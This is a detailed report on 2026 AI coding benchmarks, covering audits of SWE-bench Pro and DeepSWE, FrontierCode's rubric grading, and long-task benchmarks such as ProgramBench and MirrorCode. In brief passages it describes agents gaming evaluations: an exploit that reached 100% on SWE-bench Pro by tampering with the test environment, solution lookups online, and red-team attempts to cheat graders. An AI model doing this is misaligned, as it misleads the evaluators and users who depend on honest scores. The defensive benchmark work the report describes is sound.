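Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to miss a requirement. When a prompt asked for both an immediate and a delayed version of a feature, Claude models often built only the immediate one. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest stated requirements.

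Two other differences between the benchmarks could have affected the scores. SWE-bench Pro's instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in only 28% and 18% of their runs there. On DeepSWE, which had no such instruction, both did so in over 80% of runs. Datacurve also ran every model in one plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, which may hold some models back more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS measured 38.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in a plain harness and 50.7% in Codex. Datacurve compared its harness with the companies' own on only ten tasks, with one run each. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) rightly calls this too few to support a conclusion.

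### How far others confirmed the audit

Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it benefits from a test on which those models have much room to improve. It was also promoting its own benchmark while criticising a rival's. However, it published its tasks, harness and the agents' runs so that others could check them.

Others had already reached a similar view of SWE-bench Pro's faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, which found that weak tests were a common problem. One task asked a forum program to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer. A check that 3 is not in a certain list had to return false, although 3 was not in the list. A commenter who had audited the whole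 set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and said that a report to the project's maintainers got no reply.

OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249 (34.1%). The tasks that the filter did not flag got no such review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation. This estimate is not directly comparable with Datacurve's 32%, because OpenAI counted faulty tasks and Datacurve counted wrong verdicts. A faulty task may still grade many runs correctly, so Datacurve's figure implies a more serious problem.

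Scale AI acknowledged the faults in October 2026, when Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, released a repaired version of the benchmark. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Nearly half of these changes only affected grading files, for example to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. If changes to the grading setup and miscellaneous changes are excluded, 212 tasks (29%) had faulty instructions or tests, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate. The most common fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not mention, which fits Datacurve's finding that false rejections outnumbered false acceptances.

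The evidence that DeepSWE is almost free of errors is weaker, because it comes mainly from the company that wrote the graders. A few days after the release, Kim ran each of the 113 reference solutions against the hidden tests for its task, and four failed. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the software environment out of date. The result doesn't contradict Datacurve's 1.1%, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, but it shows that some of the graders needed repair or at least further checking.

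### Where the two benchmarks stand now

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices in mid-2026. Some developers kept using Pro with changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes altering the benchmark's files so that agents could not find answers in the history.

The repaired version, SWE-bench Pro V2, has 642 tasks. Engineers rewrote unclear instructions, and for each rewrite, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Agents can no longer reach the internet or see the repository's later history. The grader now runs in a clean copy of the environment to keep agents from tampering with the place where the tests run. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that used such tampering to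 score 100% on the original SWE-bench Pro without solving a single task. DeepSWE's version 1.1 also separates the grader from the agent.

The top models already solve nearly all of V2, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra at 96.9%. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 87.2%. These scores suggest that most of the remaining failures on the old version came from faulty tasks. But the repairs also made some tasks easier by stating exact values that agents had to guess before, and recent models may have seen the tasks in training. A set of 51 harder tasks still separates the weaker models, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

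DeepSWE still leaves models more room to improve. Claude Fable 5 had the top score on 1 July, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, from about August, lists the benchmark as not saturated. Epoch AI also tracks DeepSWE, but it takes scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check. DeepSWE's protection against contamination is weaker than it was at launch. Datacurve published the reference solutions with the tasks, so they may be in the training data of any model trained on public code since May 2026.

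## FrontierCode and the question of whether code would be accepted, June to October 2026

OpenAI and Datacurve had checked whether hidden tests graded an agent's code correctly. But maintainers also turn down working code if it is messy, ignores the project's conventions or changes more than it needs to. In March 2026 METR published a study of how many passing solutions maintainers would accept. In June Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to grade solutions by whether maintainers would accept them.

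### What maintainers thought of passing solutions

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The agents used five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the reviewers who had written each one.

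The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers' judgments vary and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

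The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 pull requests. The 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate from about 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so some of that difference may come from how strict each person was.

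Reviewers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. In the first two cases, the tests had mostly accepted a change they should have failed, but they were never meant to check quality. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

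METR told reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Other features of the study worked against them. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human fixes, and METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the hidden tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but OpenAI's audit suggests there were more, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

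The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. It found only weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

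### How Cognition built FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason for building the benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine several pull requests, and others are free-form requests from the maintainers.

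FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI had added details to its prompts so that its tests would be fair. Cognition instead expects the agent to use a short request, the code and the project's guidelines to work out what the maintainer wants. Short prompts allow more valid solutions, so the grading has to be more flexible.

Each task has a rubric. In a Hacker News discussion that streamer45 started, a member of the FrontierCode team who posts as swyx said that there were 3,000 rubric items, an average of 20 per task, and that a model judges about 60% of them. The rubrics draw on several methods:

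- Ordinary hidden tests check behaviour, and commands check that the program builds and meets the project's formatting rules.
- If an agent has chosen a different function name or error message, a model can adjust the hidden tests or the program to fit before the tests run. This is meant to prevent false rejections like those over `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified, though a careless adjustment could also hide a real fault.
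- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, as fail-to-pass tests do.
- Scope checks limit which files an agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- A model reads the change and judges whether it meets a written criterion, such as following the project's usual design.

The maintainers also tested their own rubrics. Each wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see if it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see if it would fail. Devin looked for further loopholes. Each maintainer then wrote four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

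### One task from request to score

Lu and colleagues publish a sample task from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints messages beginning with "warning:" in many places. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds this prefix and always prints to the standard error stream, the channel programs use to report problems. It must then use the function for every warning in the code. Under the guidelines, it must also format the code and add tests for anything existing tests don't cover.

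Claude Opus 4.8 consistently mishandled warnings that run over several lines, sending the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and printing the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the others will stay on the screen. The rubric includes a blocking criterion that the whole message must go through one call, so the solution scores zero even if it meets every other criterion.

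A reviewer could have corrected this with one short comment. A participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that such a solution is very different from one where the model is stuck, and proposed a test in which a simulated reviewer responds to the agent's work. swyx agreed that this would be interesting but said that it was harder to measure and that Cognition was aiming for agents that work without supervision. A zero on FrontierCode may therefore understate how useful a tool is to someone who reviews each change anyway.

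Blocking criteria determine most of the score in general, too. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) posted that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full benchmark and that 57.6% of its solutions met all the blocking criteria. If both figures come from the same runs, the passing solutions averaged 93% of the available points (53.8/57.6), and the other rubric items lowered the total by only about 4 points. FrontierCode is thus close to a pass-or-fail test, but with many more conditions than hidden tests alone impose.

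### The first results

Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning effort, averaged the five scores at each setting, and reported the best average. It gave results for three nested sets. Diamond has the 50 hardest tasks, Main adds the next 50, and Extended has all 150.

Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The best open-source model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets.

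Each set contains the one before, so the scores overlap. Subtracting the smaller sets from the larger ones gives approximate scores for three separate groups of tasks, provided a model's best setting was the same on all the sets.

| Group of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 (Diamond) | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

The gap between these two models was widest in the middle group, at 27 points. The benchmark's most quoted result comes from Diamond, where the gap was only about 10 points because both models failed nearly every task.

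Lu and colleagues published no error bars. When a commenter asked why, given that Diamond has only 50 tasks, swyx answered that each task has 20 to 40 rubric items. Those items add much less information than their number suggests, because a solution that fails one blocking criterion gets no credit for the task's other items. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to 50 than to 1,000 or more.

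Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 7 points on Diamond. Random variation between runs gives that lead a standard error of at most about 2.6 points, so Opus 4.8 was probably better on those particular tasks. For other hard tasks of the same kind, the standard error could be as large as 6 points, so it is much less certain that Opus 4.8 would lead.

### What "81% fewer errors" compares

Cognition says that FrontierCode grades code more accurately than earlier benchmarks, but Lu and colleagues word the claim in two ways. They first say that it has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, a measure that covers only false acceptances. They later say that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and their definition of misclassifications also includes false rejections. In the Hacker News discussion, swyx repeated the first version.

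If Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro are right, an 81% reduction would cut false acceptances from 8.5% of runs to 1.6%, or all errors from about 32% to 6%. Datacurve reported a lower total error rate for DeepSWE, 1.4%, but the two companies may have counted errors differently.

The reduction alone doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks and the gaps between the models. Cognition also measured the errors itself, on its own benchmark.

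### Version 1.1 and unfair use of the internet

Cognition keeps its tasks private, but they come from public projects, so an agent with internet access might find the real fix. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. But programmers look up documentation all the time, so testing an agent without internet access would be unrealistic.

Version 1.1, which Cognition was using by 23 July, allows legitimate internet use, but a run scores zero if the checks flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* sets a similar rule for that benchmark. Both rules depend on reliable detection, and NIST cautions that the figures from its own checks reflect what its tool detected and are not a definitive measure of what a model did.

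Copying a project's original pull request would not always have worked on FrontierCode. Cognition reports that in the benchmark's first version, the reference solution differed from the original pull request in 60% of the tasks. A copied fix could fail a rubric that requires more than the original contributor provided.

The revision raised Opus 4.8's score on Extended from 51.8% to 59.6%, as the chart in Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* shows, but raised Sonnet 5's only from 53.8% to 56.2%. Sonnet 5 went from 2 points ahead of Opus 4.8 to more than 3 points behind. Cognition had warned in its June post that rankings might shift slightly. Giving some runs a zero can't raise a score, so other changes must have caused the increases, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

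### How the leading scores bunched together

In the July chart of Extended scores, nine of the ten models lay between 54.6% and 64.9%. By the autumn, the top scores on Main were also close together. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.3% and Cognition's own SWE-2 with 50.0%. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 scored between 47.0% and 47.6%, so the best models of six companies were within 8 points of one another. Weaker models still trailed clearly, and the lowest of the 18 listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* scored 31.8%.

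In Miller's example of 100 tasks with five runs each, a single score has a standard error of 3.4 points. Opus 5.5's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. Its lead of more than 7 points over the group at 47% may well be real, but confirming that requires comparing the models task by task.

The best model still earned only a little over half the points, so the crowding was not ordinary saturation. Main consists of a very hard half, Diamond, and a much easier half. A model that solves nearly all of the easier half and almost none of Diamond scores about 50%, so several strong models could have stalled at that level. Version 1.1 has no separate Diamond score to check this against. In late October, Cognition replaced version 1.1 with the harder FrontierCode 2.0, on which the same models' scores are much further apart.

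### Lower scores with more thinking

Some models did worse when set to think more. Opus 5.5 got its leading score at medium effort, according to LLM Reference. In June a Hacker News commenter noticed that Opus 4.8 had scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, apparently on Diamond. Another commenter quoted 49.9% for Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. If that figure is for Extended, a lower setting did slightly better, since the model's best score on Extended was 51.8%.

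The gap between 8.2% and 5.9% could be due to chance. With 50 tasks and five runs of each, random variation between runs can by itself give such a difference a standard error of 2.3 points, as large as the gap. The effect could also be real, because an agent that works longer may change more files, and FrontierCode's scope checks can give a working solution zero for doing too much. Testing this explanation would require knowing which criteria the higher-effort runs failed.

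Such variation also matters for the ranking, because Cognition reports only each model's best setting. A commenter objected that a model with more settings has more chances of a lucky result, and swyx replied that internal checks had found no meaningful effect on the order. The arithmetic supports this for models with a similar number of settings. Near 50% on Main, random variation between runs gives a five-run average a standard error of at most 2.2 points. With that error, taking the best of five equally good settings adds about 2.6 points on average, and taking the best of three adds 1.9. But a model with only one setting gains nothing this way, and 2.6 points is twice Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

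Other commenters objected to comparing models that use very different numbers of tokens. One noted that GPT-5.5 had scored 44.7% with 21,000 tokens, while Opus 4.8 had scored 49.9% with 75,000. swyx pointed out that Cognition publishes charts of score against tokens and cost. Those charts are more useful than the main ranking for a buyer with a fixed budget.

### Subjective standards and private tasks

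One Hacker News commenter doubted that anyone could measure code quality in AI work when programmers do not agree on what it is. METR's study partly supports this objection, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Cognition has a maintainer write the criteria in advance and test them on sample solutions. This makes the grading more consistent, but the standard is still the opinion of the few people who worked on each task.

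That standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. If the reference solution often had to improve on the pull request that the project merged, some of those merged changes might have failed the rubric. METR's 68% was a human result that readers could compare with the models' scores, but Lu and colleagues offer no such baseline, so it is unclear how far 54.6% is below a competent contributor's score.

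Outsiders can't settle these questions by running the benchmark themselves. Lu and colleagues say Cognition has no current plans to release the tasks, because published tasks could leak into training data, but that any model developer may have its models tested. When a commenter asked if the tasks would become public, swyx answered "yep", which contradicts the announcement. The team also hoped an independent tester would run the benchmark.

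Epoch AI and LLM Reference both list FrontierCode scores, but they copy them from Cognition, so their pages don't confirm the results. Nobody outside Cognition can check FrontierCode's reference solutions, as Kim could with DeepSWE's because Datacurve had published them. Outsiders also can't compare results task by task to see which small leads are real.

Cognition also used different harnesses for different models, which may explain part of the gaps between the models' scores. It ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, and Epoch AI lists mini-SWE-agent and Devin as harnesses too.

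### Cognition as judge and competitor

Cognition has a large stake in the results. It sells Devin, which runs on models from several of the companies it ranks, and it develops its own models that compete with theirs. Investors valued Cognition at $48 billion in September 2026, according to Turing Post, and the company said its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion.

Cognition also uses FrontierCode in its advertising. Its *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) cites the benchmark to say that the model comes close to Claude Fable 5 at half the cost. Its *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra scores within 0.4 points of Fable 5 and costs 64% less. There is also a personal tie to Anthropic, whose customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026) features Silas Alberti, one of the people who built FrontierCode, as a satisfied user of Fable 5.

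None of this shows that Cognition has favoured anyone, and its own models have not done especially well. SWE-1.6 did poorly in June, which a Hacker News commenter took as a sign of honesty. Its successor, SWE-1.7, came ninth of the ten models in the July chart. Among the eight models Cognition compared in October, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. A company that holds the tasks could train its models on similar work without intending to cheat, and only an outside tester with its own tasks could rule that out.

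## Tests built on very long tasks and private code, May to September 2026

FrontierCode made its tasks harder by grading more than whether the code works. Between May and September 2026, Meta, Epoch AI and the company Proximal looked for the models' limits with much longer tasks, in some cases asking an agent to rebuild a whole program. Over the same period, Specific Labs did so with tasks from companies' private code, which is not on the public internet for models to train on.

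### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Meta released *ProgramBench*, a benchmark of 200 tasks, on 6 May (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). In each task, the agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with instructions for using it. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and with any internal design. It has no internet access and must finish within six hours and 1,000 steps.

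If the program sorts the lines of a text file, for example, the agent can run it on a file with a blank line, see where that line ends up, and write code that does the same. But it also has to think to try capital letters, repeated lines and a missing file. The actual programs in the test range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

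An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the hidden tests. It could read the original source code, and it recorded what the program did with many inputs. It also measured which lines of code the tests had reached and wrote more tests for the rest. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per program. Because the tests check only a program's behaviour, they can't fail a solution for naming an internal function differently, as the pylint tests on SWE-bench Verified did.

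None of the nine models in the study passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, GPT-5.5 had rebuilt one program completely at two settings of reasoning effort, using C at one and Python at the other, according to Lieret (2026) in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. On the leaderboard of 11 May, *ProgramBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting solved one of the 200 programs completely and passed at least 95% of the tests for 13.5% of them.

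Agents in the original study handed in their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the time limits did not hold the models back. But some agents barely used the time they had. GPT-5.4 issued a median of 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit. It could not see the hidden tests, so it had no direct sign that its work was unfinished. The low scores may therefore partly reflect when the agents chose to stop, which a different harness or different instructions could change.

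### Tests for commands the agent could not know about

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that some ProgramBench tasks can't be solved fairly. Its example is seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences. The hidden tests use two seqtk commands, `hrun` and `kfreq`, that the agent's instructions don't mention. The agent that wrote the tests could find them in the source code, but an agent doing the task would have to guess their names.

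This conflicts with an audit by Yang and colleagues, who reported finding no test that used an undocumented command in any of the 200 tasks.

A complete solution must pass every test, so a single unfair test is enough to make a task impossible. The rule is severe even when all the tests are fair. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 46% of the time, and with a 99% chance on each, it would almost never pass them all. Real failures tend to cluster, which makes the rule less harsh than this, but a program that works for nearly every user can still score zero. The rule doesn't explain all of the poor results, since Opus 4.7 also passed fewer than 95% of the tests for nearly every program.

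The data company Vetto later built 50 new tasks of the same kind. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* says that an audit of Meta's tasks found duplicated tests, faults in the software environments, graders that an agent could exploit and unfair requirements. For each new task, five models produce candidate tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and a further step removes duplicates. Other agents look for leaks and try to cheat the grader. Human reviewers settle unclear cases and decide which tasks to keep.

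Removing duplicate tests mainly affects partial scores. If 300 of a program's 770 tests checked its help screen, an agent could score 39% by copying the help text. Removing the repeats would lower that score, but it wouldn't change whether a solution passed every test. Removing unfair tests, however, can make an impossible task possible.

### MirrorCode's design and budget

Epoch AI and METR were working on a similar benchmark at the same time. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results on 10 April and noted that METR had funded the project and helped develop it. The full version, released on 26 June, contains 25 programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

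As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program but can't see its code or use the internet. MirrorCode differs mainly in showing the agent many of the tests. According to Epoch AI, it hides 34% of the tests on average, and the agent can use a tool to check its work against the rest any number of times. The hidden tests catch an agent that merely stores the right answers to the visible ones. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible or hidden.

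The grader runs the agent's code in a separate environment without the original program, so a solution that calls the original will fail. Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt, a far larger budget than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that tests on SWE-bench Pro typically allow between 473,000 and 16 million tokens per task. The original MirrorCode study set no time limit, and one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human involved.

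### The 14-hour rebuild of gotree

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code in the language Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, so the model was between 6 and 49 times as fast. The range is wide because the human time is an estimate. Even at the low end of that estimate, the model cost about $3 per hour of human work.

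Under the benchmark's own rule, Opus 4.7 failed the task. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Most users would never notice the fault, so it is still reasonable to call this a successful rebuild.

The same ambiguity may explain a disagreement about the largest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* says that no model solved any of them. But *The bitter lesson for robotics, AIs complete week-long programming tasks* (Clark, 2026) quotes the MirrorCode paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both statements could be true if the new version of pkl missed a few tests, as the new version of gotree did.

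Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that scored above 99%. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Opus 4.7 had the highest average solve rate, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. With only 25 programs, the standard error of a single score can be as high as 10 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

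These percentages are not comparable with those on MirrorCode's current leaderboard, which drops the small programs. Its 90 runs per model cover only 15 medium and large programs. The model tries to rebuild each program three times in each of two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada.

### Why Opus 4.7 did so much better on MirrorCode

Opus 4.7 completed none of ProgramBench's programs but more than half of MirrorCode's, although both benchmarks require a perfect result. Program size doesn't explain the difference well, because half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, while gotree, a MirrorCode program, has nearly twice that many.

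The visible tests probably account for much of the difference. An agent can learn from them which features matter, and a failed test shows that the work isn't finished. An agent on ProgramBench has to decide for itself what to try and when to stop. Unfair hidden tests may have lowered the ProgramBench scores further.

Opus 4.7 also did much less work on ProgramBench, where it cost an average of $3.81 per task, compared with $251 on gotree. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task on ProgramBench and did worse than Opus 4.7.

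Memorised code could have helped models on either benchmark, because most or all of the original programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the models for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may still have raised the scores.

Yang and colleagues tested for the same effect by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original, which makes memorized code harder to reproduce. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but rose for all three GPT models. The requirement also pushed many agents towards Python, which may have suited some of them better, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memorization.

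A reader commenting under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises a different objection, that many of the programs are collections of small, standard functions, so a long task is really a series of short ones. This seems fair for a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but less so for an interpreter, whose parts depend heavily on one another. Even for a toolkit, the agent has to keep thousands of details consistent over many hours, which shorter benchmarks don't test.

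### FrontierSWE's 20-hour tasks

Proximal's FrontierSWE includes long tasks that go beyond copying a program. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. In one, the agent must rebuild the version-control program git in the language Zig. In others, it must decode speech from recordings of brain activity or train a weather-forecasting model.

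Each task has a score from 0 to 100%, because some tasks, such as weather modelling, have no single correct solution to match. An AI model's result is its average score over five runs of every task, at its highest reasoning effort and in the benchmark's own simple harness. Partial scores can show progress on tasks that no model completes, but a score of 50% means something different for a weather forecast than for a copy of git.

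Claude Fable 5 took first place on the earlier version of the benchmark. In a post collected by Backlist, Proximal called this the largest jump in ability since the benchmark's release. Proximal said Fable 5 worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and reached the top of the scale on some. A model still making progress after 20 hours may be limited by the time allowed, so its score doesn't show how long it could have kept working.

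### Real-SWE's tasks from company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published in September, describes ten tasks based on code that the company licensed from other businesses. The sources include an event-invitation app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Many of the public tools that the code uses are familiar to the models, but neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so the models can't have learned the fix from a public repository.

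In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax authority based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever arrangement the business uses. If the authority rejects an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, the service must file the sale with the authority under the invoice number.

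The request contains these rules in a single dense paragraph. The agent has to find out for itself where the code stores each business's settings and which files need to change. It can also call simulated versions of the tax service and the company's ledger.

Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, with eight runs per task, for 640 runs in total. It mostly used each company's own harness, as an engineer at work would.

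| Model | Harness | Successful runs out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

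### How little ten tasks can show

If the 80 runs were independent, Fable 5.1's score would have a standard error of 5.4 points. But eight runs of the billing task mostly show how well a model handles that one task. In the worst case, a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, so the repeats add nothing. The standard error is then that of ten results:

√(0.388 × 0.612/10) ≈ 0.154, or about 15 points.

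The 95% interval would run from roughly 9% to 69%. The true error probably lies between these extremes. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are evenly spread, ten tasks give a standard error of 15.8 points with one run each, 10.2 with eight runs each and 9.1 even with unlimited runs.

Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is only four runs, which is weak evidence that it is better at this kind of work. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 18 runs, or 22.5 points, and how convincing that is depends on how many tasks the lead came from. Two tasks that Fable 5.1 always solved and GPT-5.6 Sol never did would account for 16 of those runs. If the other two came from a third task, the lead would have a standard error of about 12 points and could still be due to chance. If the 18 runs were spread across most of the tasks, the evidence would be much stronger.

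GPT-5.6 Sol's last place is another reason for caution, since it was among the top four entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. It may be weak at work on company code, or these ten tasks may happen to suit it poorly.

Private task sets can be larger. SWE-bench Pro includes 276 private tasks that Deng and colleagues drew from 18 startup codebases, and a score on them would have a standard error of at most 3 points if the tasks were independent. Models also did far worse on those tasks than on the public ones, so the choice of ten tasks does not fully explain Real-SWE's low scores.

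### Exact specifications and unstated requirements

When the task is to copy a program, the original serves as the specification. If the agent rebuilding gotree doesn't know how a command treats an empty file, it can run the original to see. On MirrorCode, it can also check its answer immediately. A long task like this becomes a series of questions with definite answers, and an agent that works fast and doesn't tire can go through thousands of them.

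The agent fixing the billing service has no correct version to copy. It can test whether its code runs, but it has to judge from the request and the existing code whether the result is what the company wants. If it misreads who is exempt from tax, it may write tests that repeat the mistake. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models similarly struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints.

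This difference helps explain how a model could do weeks of work on gotree while newer models failed most of Real-SWE's tasks. A task's length is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless it is also clear how much the agent has to work out about what the user wants.

Success on MirrorCode is strong evidence that an agent can do a large, well-defined job without help, such as translating an old program into a new language when the original is available to check against. It is weaker evidence that the agent could design a new program or write code that people would want to maintain. On ProgramBench, solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt FFmpeg could pass them all and still be too slow to use.

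Success on Real-SWE is closer to what an employer needs, but failure is harder to interpret. Specific Labs says its graders require only behaviour that the request states or an agent could reasonably discover, but admits that the requests are "slightly underspecified". An agent may fail because it can't do the work, because it missed a clue in the code, or because it chose a reasonable reading of the request that the grader rejects. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the code is private. With ten tasks, a single unfair grader would lower the highest possible score to 90%.

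## The test reported in November 2026 and what it found

On 12 November 2026, Toptal asked how reliable AI coding tools are. It was probably writing about FrontierCode 2.0, the harder version of Cognition's benchmark, which Cognition had released on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8%. The other six models in Cognition's comparison scored below 30%.

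### Why FrontierCode 2.0 is the likeliest match

Identifying the test as FrontierCode 2.0 is an inference, because Toptal's headline and summary do not name it. The summary mentions a new benchmark for AI coding tools and gaps between the scores of models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. FrontierCode 2.0 was 16 days old at the time, and those two models are at the top of its table. Cognition had also promoted it as separating models more clearly than earlier tests.

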